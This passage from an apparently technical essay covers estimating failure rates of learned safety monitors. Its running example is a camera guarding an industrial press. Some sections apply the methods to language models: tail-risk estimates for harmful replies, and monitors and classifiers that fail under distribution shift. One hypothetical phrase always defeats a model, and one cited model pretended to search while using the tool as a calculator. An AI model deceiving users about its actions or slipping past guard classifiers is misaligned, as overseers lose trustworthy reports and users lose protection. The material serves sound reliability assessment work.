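At first the doubt makes little difference, but eventually each further success lowers the confidence. A monitor with a PFD of 0.0002 should miss about six of 30,000 people, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the test. With a 5% doubt, confidence never rises above 93%, so no number of successes is enough to reach 95%.

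Salako and Zhao proved that the confidence eventually falls to zero for any smooth prior, however small the doubt about positive correlation. A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), extends the method to partial priors and to tests with failures. A few misses can even help in the long run, because a test with both successes and misses is clearly not repeating its first result. An assessor could address part of the doubt more easily by covering the camera's lens and rerunning some of the tests. If the scoring program still reports no misses, the test is faulty.

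### Where could the 90% come from?

One possible source of earlier evidence is the way the developers worked. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident in a PFD of 10⁻³ partly because the developers had to meet SIL 3. But no data connect the prescribed techniques with a failure rate, so the 90% figure only expresses an unmeasured assumption as a percentage. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments on how well compliance with standards supports such predictions. These experiments would be difficult because good safety-critical software should show no faults after its final checks and no failures in service, so there would be little to count.

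The record of similar products is a better source in principle. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests finding what fraction of similar systems with similar checks proved as good as hoped after long use, then allowing for doubts about the data. For the press, the assessor would need to know that about nine in ten similar monitors had a PFD of at most 0.0002. Showing this at 95% confidence for even one monitor takes nearly 15,000 demands. If the supplier trained them all on the same images, they may also share a blind spot, which would make ten good records much weaker evidence than they seem.

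Tests of an earlier version do not count towards the current version's failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same rule. The earlier results can still inform the prior if the assessor can argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues provide a method for this, using a joint prior for the old and new failure rates. That argument is hard to make for a retrained network, which may have become worse at some things.

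Verification is the strongest basis in the work on cars, but mostly for parts that are not learned. The 2019 paper's example of support for the 90% is a simple safety channel that backs up the learned driving software. That channel uses no machine learning, and engineers can check it by conventional methods. In the press, the safety channel is the monitor, which is learned. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has yet found how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

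Suppliers will often have their own test results. If these are for the same version and follow the operational profile, the assessor can count them directly toward the test instead of turning them into a prior. A supplier who has already staged 1,000 intrusions without a miss needs 497 more. Also using the 1,000 to justify the 90% would count the same evidence twice.

Salako and Muhammad recommend using structured methods to question experts, and repeating the calculation for each value if several are defensible. If experts on the press monitor give figures from 70% to 90%, the required test ranges from 1,164 demands down to 415. A cautious assessor would choose 1,164, which saves 333 demands, or about two weeks of staged intrusions. That saving is worthwhile, but collecting and defending the evidence for the 70% figure could take just as long.

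### Software that may have no faults

For some conventional software, an assessor can also defend the belief that the program may have no faults at all. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines perfect software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment, and limits the idea to systems simple enough for this to be possible. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine the probability of perfection with evidence about failure rates.

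Salako and Zhao use the example of a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults. With the press's target of 0.002, this belief would require 1,048 demands without a failure, only slightly fewer than the 1,164 for someone who is 70% sure of a PFD of 0.0002. It makes much more difference over a long period. Software with a PFD of 0.0002 has a 14% chance of handling 10,000 demands without a failure, whereas software that is fault-free with 70% probability has at least a 70% chance, however many demands come. Doubts about independence also do less damage. With a 1% doubt, confidence in the press's target would keep rising towards 98.6%, because fault-free software can explain a perfect record of any length. (The same belief can help with two-channel systems if one channel is very simple.)

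A single real miss invalidates this argument, because a fault-free program cannot fail. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the program is fault-free drops to zero. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst case then becomes software that fails almost every time, unless the assessor has also defended beliefs about PFDs above zero.

Learned monitors usually have known errors from the start. To support a lower limit above zero for the PFD, Salako and Muhammad cite, among other evidence, a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which every detector still made mistakes. But errors on single images do not strictly rule out a PFD of zero, because a monitor might still catch every intruder at some point during the intrusion.

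The assessor has no positive reason to believe that the press monitor is perfect. A simple reactor program is short enough for engineers to compare with a precise specification and perhaps prove that it matches. A person detector has no such specification, and its errors on test images show that it has learned the task imperfectly. Retraining may remove a known error, but it gives no reason to think that no others remain. The assessor would therefore have to work with a small PFD above zero, which means that each further demand brings another chance of a miss.

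## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

When test intrusions follow the operational profile, most show an upright person in good light, whom the press monitor will almost certainly detect. Statisticians have developed several ways to learn more from fewer tests, but each requires something extra, such as a good guess about where the failures are or a simulator that can vary a case at will. An assessor also needs to know whether a method gives an upper bound on the PFD or only an estimate, because an estimate can be right on average without limiting how high the true PFD could be.

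### Testing the hard cases more often

In importance sampling, the tester draws demands from a distribution q that contains more dangerous cases than the operational profile Pr, then gives each miss a weight that corrects for this:

PFD ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · Pr(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the test demands and F marks the misses, as before. The weight Pr/q is the correction needed for the extra kneeling trials under TR 5469. The estimate is right on average, as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every demand that the monitor can miss.

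Suppose the assessor stages 1,000 intrusions at the press:

| Intruder | Share in service | Share in test | Weight of a miss | Tests | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 98.9% | 40% | 2.47 | 400 | 0 |
| Kneeling | 1% | 30% | 0.0333 | 300 | 6 |
| Lying behind the tool | 0.1% | 30% | 0.00333 | 300 | 30 |

The weighted misses add up to 6 × 0.0333 + 30 × 0.00333 = 0.3, so the estimated PFD is 0.3/1,000 = 0.0003. An ordinary test of the same length would have contained 0.3 misses on average, too few to estimate the PFD reliably. The standard formula for sampling error gives a range of about 0.00014 to 0.00046, well below the target of 0.002.

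This range is misleading, because upright people make up 98.9% of real intruders and contribute nothing to it. A monitor that misses 0.3% of them would catch all 400 in the test 30% of the time, and its PFD would be about 0.0033, eleven times the estimate. By the rule of three, 400 upright intrusions without a miss support an upper bound of 0.75% on that group's miss rate, which allows a PFD of 0.0074. A thousand ordinary tests without a miss would have supported a bound of 0.003. To get the upright group's contribution below 0.002, the assessor needs about 1,480 upright intrusions, almost as many as an ordinary test needs for the same bound. Importance sampling therefore reduces the testing needed for a bound only if other evidence shows that the easy cases are safe.

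The result is worse if the test leaves out a kind of demand. Suppose 0.5% of real intruders climb over the fence on a ladder, the monitor misses all of them, and nobody thought to include ladders in the test plan. The PFD is then 0.0053, but the calculation still gives 0.0003 with the same narrow range. More tests from the same plan would narrow the range further without correcting the estimate.

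Ding Zhao, Henry Lam and colleagues applied importance sampling to a simulated automated car in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2016). They fitted a statistical model to recorded lane changes by human drivers, then skewed it toward drivers who cut in dangerously. A thousand simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. The result covers one type of crash, the frontal collision after a cut-in. It also depends on the fitted model, because weighting the results cannot account for a manoeuvre that real drivers make but the model never generates.

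The same method works on a language model's replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and sample replies from the altered version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can mix some of the original model into the sampler to ensure that it can produce every reply the original can.

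They tried this on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, comparing 1,000 weighted samples per request with 10,000 ordinary ones. The two estimates mostly agreed, and 500 weighted samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹².

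A PFD averages over all the requests that users make, so a probability for one fixed request is also not a PFD. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in ways not meant to trick the target, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, vary the inputs instead. Their program starts with a small number of test inputs, learns which regions of the input space produce errors, and concentrates the sampling there. For language models with error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, the standard error is about 1% of the estimate. However, the standard error only measures scatter among the inputs that the sampler reached, so it can't reveal errors on kinds of input that the sampler missed.

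### Approaching a failure in steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use it to estimate how often random disturbances of an input make a neural network fail. They need a score s that rises as the network gets closer to failing and reaches 0 when it fails. With intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

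P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

For the press, this would require a simulator that produces images of intrusions. The score could be the monitor's threshold minus its highest detection score during the intrusion. The assessor simulates 1,000 intrusions and keeps the 100 that came closest to a miss. The program then makes small random changes to these, such as a slightly lower posture or dimmer light, and discards any change that makes the person easier to detect than in the easiest of the 100. It also has to favour likely variations over unlikely ones, so that the new cases still follow the profile. Once there are 1,000 cases again, the assessor keeps the hardest 100 and repeats the process.

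Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If the hardest 10% in the sixth round are all misses, the estimated miss rate is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. This takes thousands of simulated intrusions, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million on average to produce one miss.

The method assumes that a series of near misses leads to each kind of failure. Suppose one intruder in 2,000 wears a reflective suit, and the monitor misses everyone who does. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 1,000 simulated intruders wears one, and small changes to posture and light will never add one. The assessor could then estimate a PFD of 10⁻⁶ for a monitor whose true PFD is at least 0.0005. The theory of splitting covers random error in the estimate, but not failures that the sampler cannot reach.

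Text is harder to change gradually than an image, because there is nothing halfway between two words. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to the model's internal activations. It uses a benchmark by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, in which the rare event is a small language model picking one particular word or word fragment as the next in a random text. Parulekar and Liu could check their estimates against the true probabilities, which were already known from running more than 4 billion random inputs through each model. They chose 256 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

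For the rarest events, importance sampling over texts often found no input that produced the event, and so estimated its probability as exactly zero. Splitting rarely had this problem, and its estimates were close to the true value on average, but their errors varied widely from one event to another. Splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence to be combined with tests on real inputs, not as certification.

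Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting without access to a model's internals. Their program turns random vectors into strings of tokens, sends them to the model, and guides the splitting by how long or repetitive the reply is. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of an extremely long reply. The probabilities are useful for comparing models under identical conditions. But people don't write prompts by drawing random vectors, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in deployment.

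### Extending a trend

A developer can also measure how the worst cases grow as a test gets larger, and extend the trend beyond the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for harmful replies in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then keep only the ten queries with the highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a straight line for many distributions. They fit that line and extend it to rarer queries.

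The straight line means that a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p for the worst query by a constant. In this made-up example, the constant is 2/3:

| Number of queries | ln p of the worst query | p of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.9 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −3.1 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.0 | 0.13 | Forecast |

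Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

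This is useful to a developer as an early warning, but an assessor who asks for a 95% bound needs a figure that is too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts come without error margins, and no one knows how large a safety factor they would need. Most of the tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term.

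The "deployment" queries in these experiments came from the same generator as the test queries. Suppose instead that one user in 50,000 types a phrase that always defeats the model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and in that case the forecast in the table stays at 0.13 for 100,000 queries. But among 100,000 real users, there is an 86% chance that at least one types the phrase, and for that query p is 1.

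Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, using 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. They accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of the rewordings from a random sample of the other 30%. This was easier than forecasting a deployment because both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests.

All these methods extrapolate from what a model does on actual inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that could detect a dangerous tendency without first finding an input that triggers it. One of Wu and Hilton's methods is a step towards this. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favours the target word and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, which turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million artificial ones, and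 counts how many of these produce the target word.

The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent. In the experiments by Parulekar and Liu, they evidently weren't, because the method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but an assessor couldn't assume that the method would also overestimate for another model. The benchmark's models also have at most four layers, far fewer than a current language model.

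### Dividing the inputs into cells

If a tester divides the possible inputs into cells, and cell i has a share pᵢ of the operational profile and a failure probability θᵢ, then

PFD = Σ pᵢθᵢ.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use this sum for image classifiers. They make the cells small and estimate each cell's share pᵢ and how robustly the classifier gives the right answer within it. The result is a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. For a camera monitor, this would again be a figure per image, not per intrusion.

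Small cells require many more tests if the tester estimates each one separately, as Haensel and colleagues do with Laplace's rule. Without the division into cells, 500 successful tests gave an estimate of 0.002. If the tester divides them among 100 equally likely cells, each has five, and the estimate is 1/(5 + 2), or 0.14. Getting back to 0.002 would take 498 successful tests in every cell, or 49,800 in total. The estimate is worse with cells, even though the test results are the same, because the rule treats a success in one cell as no evidence about the cell next to it. A tester who assumes that neighbouring cells behave alike needs fewer tests, but has to defend that assumption.

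For a fixed profile, the ordinary formula gives a bound without cells. Cells become useful when the profile changes, because the tester can keep the results, change the weights, and run extra tests only in cells that have become more common. Haensel and colleagues designed their method for fleets of self-driving cars that move to a new city.

Cells would also help if someone could prove that the monitor never fails in some of them. If the proofs covered 99.9% of the profile, the PFD would be at most 0.001 even if the monitor failed everywhere else. This would be a true bound that depended only on the proofs and the estimated share of the profile in each cell. The number of cells makes this difficult. Classifying each of just 100 pixels as light or dark gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰, and a camera image has far more pixels.

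A tester could define cells by posture, distance and lighting instead. Five postures, ten distances and ten light levels give only 500 cells, but each contains an enormous variety of images, so the tester can't prove a result for all of them and has to go back to sampling. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their prototype on simplified case studies, which is reasonable for a first version but leaves open how well the estimates would match failures in service.

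### Comparing simulated rates with service

The most direct way to test a simulation is to publish its predicted failure rate before release and count the failures afterwards. OpenAI has done something close to this for its language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies, and the share it marks as failures is the predicted rate. After release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model.

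They compared 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three models. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the observed rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction was for using a web search tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If an estimated PFD of 0.0001 were too low by the same factor, the true PFD would be 0.0021, just above the press's limit.

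A high correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because common failures tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation. But among 11 categories whose rate had shifted by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools available to the model. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The comparison cannot reveal failures that the grader overlooks, because the same grader produced both figures.

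Outsiders can try a version of this with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate 95% of the time. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in these older conversations.

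None of this reveals very rare failures. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a failure support only an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it. This is also importance sampling, so it would need the same assurance that the sampler reaches every kind of failure.

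A chatbot produces enough traffic to check a forecast within weeks. By contrast, a supplier with 1,000 presses would see only about 500 real intrusions a year, and at a PFD of 0.0003 the monitors would miss about one every seven years. The supplier can still check a simulator on hard cases, where misses are common enough to count. If the simulator predicts that the monitor misses 2% of kneeling people, then 300 staged intrusions by kneeling actors should produce about six misses. Twenty misses would show that the simulator is wrong about kneeling people, and would be a reason to distrust its much smaller figure for people who stand.

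## Does a rate measured in testing hold in service?

Suppose the press monitor detects the person in all 1,497 staged intrusions, and the assessor accepts a PFD of 0.002 at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the version tested and to demands like those in the test. Factory conditions may not have matched the test even at first, and both the factory and the monitor will change over the years. The PFD in service can therefore be well above 0.002 even if nobody attacks the monitor.

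### Demands the test left out

If 1% of real intruders belong to a kind that the tests left out, and the monitor misses all of them, the PFD is at least 0.01, whatever the tests showed. The monitor then fails to stop the press about once in 200 years instead of once in 1,000.

Dario and colleagues measured how much a change of conditions can affect a model's error rate. Their runway model, built for clear daylight, made an error on 20.2% of ordinary test images. They then added artificial fog or noise to the same images at three strengths. Fog raised the error rate to between 24% and 29%, and noise raised it to between 32% and 82%, which nobody could have worked out from the 20.2%.

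A milder mismatch occurs when the test includes every kind of demand but in the wrong proportions. If no kind is more than R times as common in service as in the test, every term in the sum for the PFD grows by a factor of at most R, so

PFD in service ≤ R × PFD in the test.

An assessor who can defend R = 2 has to demonstrate a PFD of 0.001 in testing instead of 0.002, which takes 2,995 demands. In the earlier example, one intruder in 1,000 kneels in one plant and one in 20 kneels in the other, so R is 50. If the test left out a kind of demand entirely, R is infinite and the bound is useless.

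The assessor therefore needs a good list of the kinds of people who might get in. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the scenes that defeat common detectors into three groups: people who are partly hidden, people in unusual poses, and people in clothing such as a fire protection suit. Most training sets mainly show people walking or standing, so other suppliers can expect similar weaknesses. No such list will be complete, but each kind added to the test reduces the share of cases that the assessor has to argue about.

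### Misses that come in runs

Take a detector that misses a person in 5% of frames, and a monitor that fails only if the detector misses the person in five frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the PFD is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. But suppose that the detector misses 1% of people in every frame, and misses everyone else in 4.04% of frames, independently. The average miss rate is still 5%, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. The PFD is now

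0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0404⁵ ≈ 0.01.

This is five times the press's target and more than 30,000 times the figure for independent frames. Waiting for 50 frames instead of five would still leave it at 0.01.

Testers can find this problem in the recordings. If frames were independent, the detector would miss 5% of the frames that follow a miss. In the second case it misses 23% of them, and after four straight misses it is almost certain to miss the next frame too. The Munich detector is likely to miss the man tying his shoe in consecutive frames like this, and also a person hidden behind a large box, another weakness Kurzidem and colleagues identified.

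In cars, too, the length of a run of misses matters more than the average miss rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that missed every second frame would never cause this crash, even with a miss rate of 50%. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), one car followed another. Collisions fell as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but did not fall further beyond that. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

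*The missing link* (2021), which offers a template for safety cases, requires developers to state how they calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence from patterns of frame errors. They may need a different formula for each condition because rain, for example, can disturb many frames in a row.

An assessor who counts whole intrusions does not need such a formula, because a run of misses within one intrusion counts as one failure. The separate doubt that Salako and Zhao address remains, which is whether one demand is independent of the next. It also applies to image test sets. The 2,212 images in the runway test show only 79 runways, and Dario and colleagues split their training data by runway because images of the same runway are so similar. If a model's success depended mainly on the runway, a perfect score on all 2,212 images would support only a claim that the error rate is below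 about 4%, compared with 0.14% if the images were treated as independent.

### Monitors that guard another model

A monitor that checks another model's work has to act when that model is wrong, which tends to happen on unusual inputs. Its average performance on ordinary inputs may say little about those occasions. Dario and colleagues' results show how much the share of errors caught can vary:

| Test images | Images on which the model erred | Errors caught by the out-of-distribution detector | Errors caught by the monitor of internal features |
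|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 21% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 16% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 6% |

On ordinary images, the two monitors looked equally good. Under heavy noise, the model made four times as many errors, and the monitor of internal features caught a much smaller share of them. Dario and colleagues explain that whatever disturbs the model also disturbs a monitor that relies on the model's internal values. The out-of-distribution detector again rejected every image under noise, but it missed most errors under the blur. The researchers suggest using it as a first filter, then checking the remaining images with the other monitor. Under the medium blur, the two together still missed about 71% of the errors.

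Better out-of-distribution detectors would not solve the problem. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) combined three sets of familiar images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects of new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments. It did worse when the images showed known objects with altered brightness, blur or pixelation.

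The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and in service it could be much worse. For example, a model might be wrong on 6% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. If half of the images are unfamiliar, the perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, the detector catches 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

Like Ferreira and colleagues, Guérin and colleagues would score a monitor by the model errors it catches. They also recommend fitting the monitor only to training images that the model gets right, so that it does not learn to treat the others as normal. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The change takes little effort, but the monitor still falls far short of a PFD of 0.002.

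### Errors in the labels

For every demand in a test, someone has to record whether the monitor acted correctly, and some of these records will be wrong. Let a be the probability that a correct stop goes into the record as a miss, and b the probability that a miss goes in as a correct stop. The test then measures

(1 − b) × PFD + a × (1 − PFD).

With a true PFD of 0.0002, a = 0.001 and b = 0, the measured rate is 0.0012, six times the true rate. Testers can correct this by rechecking every recorded miss, since there will be few of them. Misses recorded as successes are harder to find. If one miss in five goes unnoticed, the assessor needs 1,871 demands without a recorded miss instead of 1,497. If the person who labels the images overlooks the same people as the detector, b is 1 for those people, and no number of demands will reveal the fault. This could easily happen if labellers start from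 boxes that a detector has already drawn.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that ten widely used test sets had wrong labels on an average of at least 3.3% of their examples (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Labels with that error rate would have to be rechecked before anyone could use them to measure a miss rate of 0.2%.

One remedy is to have several people label the same images. In an example from ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, two people label every image independently and a third labels a random 10%. This shows how often labellers disagree, but they may all miss a man in dark overalls behind the tool. Some images may have no correct label. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog brightened so much that they question whether it should still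 count as a dog. Staged intrusions largely avoid these difficulties.

### Drift

ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of gradual change. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the seasons change or someone replaces a sensor. In concept drift, the correct response to the same input changes.

Guérin and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how damaging data drift can be. As they made test images brighter in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. At the press, suppose that the monitor misses 0.05% of people in the old workwear and 5% of people in a new reflective kind. Once a fifth of intruders wear the new kind, the PFD is

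0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0104.

Software could check the average brightness of the camera images every day and warn of a dirty lens or a failing lamp. This check would not detect the new workwear, because nearly all the footage shows an empty press. To detect that change, the owner could stage 100 intrusions every year, which takes about 25 hours. If a fifth of the actors wear the new workwear, there is a 65% chance that the monitor misses at least one intrusion. If all of them wear it, the chance is over 99%, so the yearly test should concentrate on whatever has changed.

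Concept drift occurs, for example, when an owner speeds up the press. The monitor still detects each person as quickly as before, but the stop may now come too late. The images and the network's outputs are the same as before, so no statistical check on them would detect the problem. The only protection is a rule that anyone who changes the press must have the monitor's requirements reviewed.

### Retraining and updates

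If the yearly test reveals the weakness with the new workwear, the supplier will want to retrain the network. The retrained network counts as a new monitor. ISO/IEC applies IEC 61508's rules on software modification to AI. Developers analyse the impact of the change, verify the changed and affected modules again and, depending on the impact, revalidate the complete system. ISO/IEC adds that they should plan for such changes during development and define what each will require. In conventional software, the impact analysis may show that only one module needs retesting, but retraining can affect the whole network.

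The supplier can test the new version on the old recordings if the developers have not used them to develop it. If the old version missed one of them and the developers retrained the network to fix that miss, the recording is no longer a fair test. Recordings from the old camera are of little use if the update includes a new camera.

Engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical equipment to assess its successors. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a conservative Bayesian method for doing this with software. A simple calculation shows the limits of such arguments. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old monitor meets the target and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the probability that both beliefs are true is at least

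0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

Because of the update, the assessor can defend only 85% confidence instead of 95%, although everyone involved thinks the update was probably an improvement.

A monitor's PFD can also change when developers update only the model it guards. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Further training could make the controller's own driving safer but the car less safe, because the monitor became less effective. For example, suppose the controller causes 100 dangerous situations before training and the monitor misses 10% of them, which leaves 10. If the controller causes only 50 after training, but they are of a new kind and the monitor misses 30% of them, 15 remain. Developers therefore have to retest the pair after a change to either part. The same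 applies to a classifier that guards a language model, because its demands are the exchanges in which that particular model would have given dangerous help.

### Limiting the claim to an operational design domain

Engineers can make a claim easier to defend by limiting it to the conditions stated in the system's operational design domain (ODD), a concept from automated driving. The ODD for the runway model requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with the usual markings. The aircraft must also be within a certain approach path, for example no more than three nautical miles from the runway. Kurzidem and colleagues include limits on how people move, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second.

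Writing down the ODD also helps expose unsuitable data. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of their 12,212 training images showed the aircraft within the approach path, and they removed the rest.

The ODD limits what the supplier promises, but demands outside it will still occur. Suppose that the PFD is 0.001 within the ODD and that 1% of intrusions occur outside it, for example in poor light. If the press keeps running and the monitor misses all of those people, the overall PFD is about 0.011. The press therefore needs a check that stops it when conditions leave the ODD. To meet the overall target of 0.002, this check has to work in about 90% of those cases:

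0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199.

A check of this quality is realistic for simple conditions. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, describe one for a model that inspects welds at a Renault plant. They degraded images until the model's performance fell sharply, and used the results to set limits on brightness and blur. An independent laboratory tested the check on 11,000 images. The check flagged 90% to 100% of images with medium or strong disturbances, but also raised too many false alarms. In the case of the press, each false alarm would stop the machine unnecessarily.

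Other conditions are much harder to check. Dario and colleagues had no weather data, so their ODD monitor could verify the aircraft's position but not whether it was flying in clear daylight. At the press, a light sensor can detect when the hall is too dark. But if the supplier excludes kneeling people from the ODD, the press can stop for a kneeling person only if some device recognises that person, which the press's monitor failed to do.

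Khlaaf proposes ODDs for general-purpose AI models as well. Developers would describe the application, the people involved, how the system takes in data and delivers results, the protected groups it may affect and the assets at stake. They would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. Khlaaf argues that assessing a model for every conceivable use is intractable, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not a generic vehicle.

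This approach works well for a company that builds a narrow product. An assistant that accepts only part numbers and delivery dates has an ODD that ordinary software can enforce. A general chatbot accepts any text, and its provider cannot check the intended use with a sensor. A question about a toxic chemical may come from a student, a safety officer or a poisoner. The provider could train a second classifier to reject requests outside the ODD, but that classifier would need its own PFD, which would raise the same estimation problems. Khlaaf's framework helps a provider decide which uses to assess, but it can't keep users within those uses.

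### Counting misses in service

ISO/IEC recommends collecting field data to check whether a system still meets its targets. At the press, it is easy to count the times the monitor acted. The owner can sort these into real intrusions and false alarms, and measure how long each detection took. An increase from one frame to four would be an early warning.

Missed detections usually leave no trace. If the monitor misses a fitter who gets past the fence, clears some scrap and leaves unhurt, its log shows an empty press. The fitter has little reason to report the miss, especially if entry was forbidden. An owner who counts only injuries will underestimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A log without misses doesn't show that the monitor works, because a camera with a covered lens would produce the same log.

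To count misses, the owner needs a second record of who was inside. A pressure mat on the floor would detect people whatever they wear and however they kneel, while a second camera with a similar network might miss the same people as the first. If a supplier fitted mats at 1,000 presses, three years of intrusions would provide enough demands to test the target of 0.002, but at 100 presses this would take 30 years.

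A language-model provider has plenty of traffic but has to look for misses among the exchanges that its classifier allowed. Suppose reviewers read 300,000 of these, chosen at random, and find no dangerous reply. If they would have recognised every dangerous reply they read, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most one allowed exchange in 100,000 is dangerous. But if the classifier correctly blocks only one exchange in 10,000, there could still be one miss for every ten correct blocks, a PFD of about 9%.

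The supplier should decide in advance what to do if the rate looks too high. According to *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), the response may include switching to a backup, restricting operation and reconsidering the safety case. The supplier of the 1,000 presses would investigate every known miss, and could also agree to withdraw the model after four of them in one year. At a PFD of 0.002, the presses would average about one miss a year, and the supplier would withdraw a good model in only 2% of years. If the PFD had risen to 0.01, the supplier would withdraw the model within a year 73% of the time, but only 24% of the time if half of the misses went undiscovered.

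## What happens to the rate when someone chooses the inputs?

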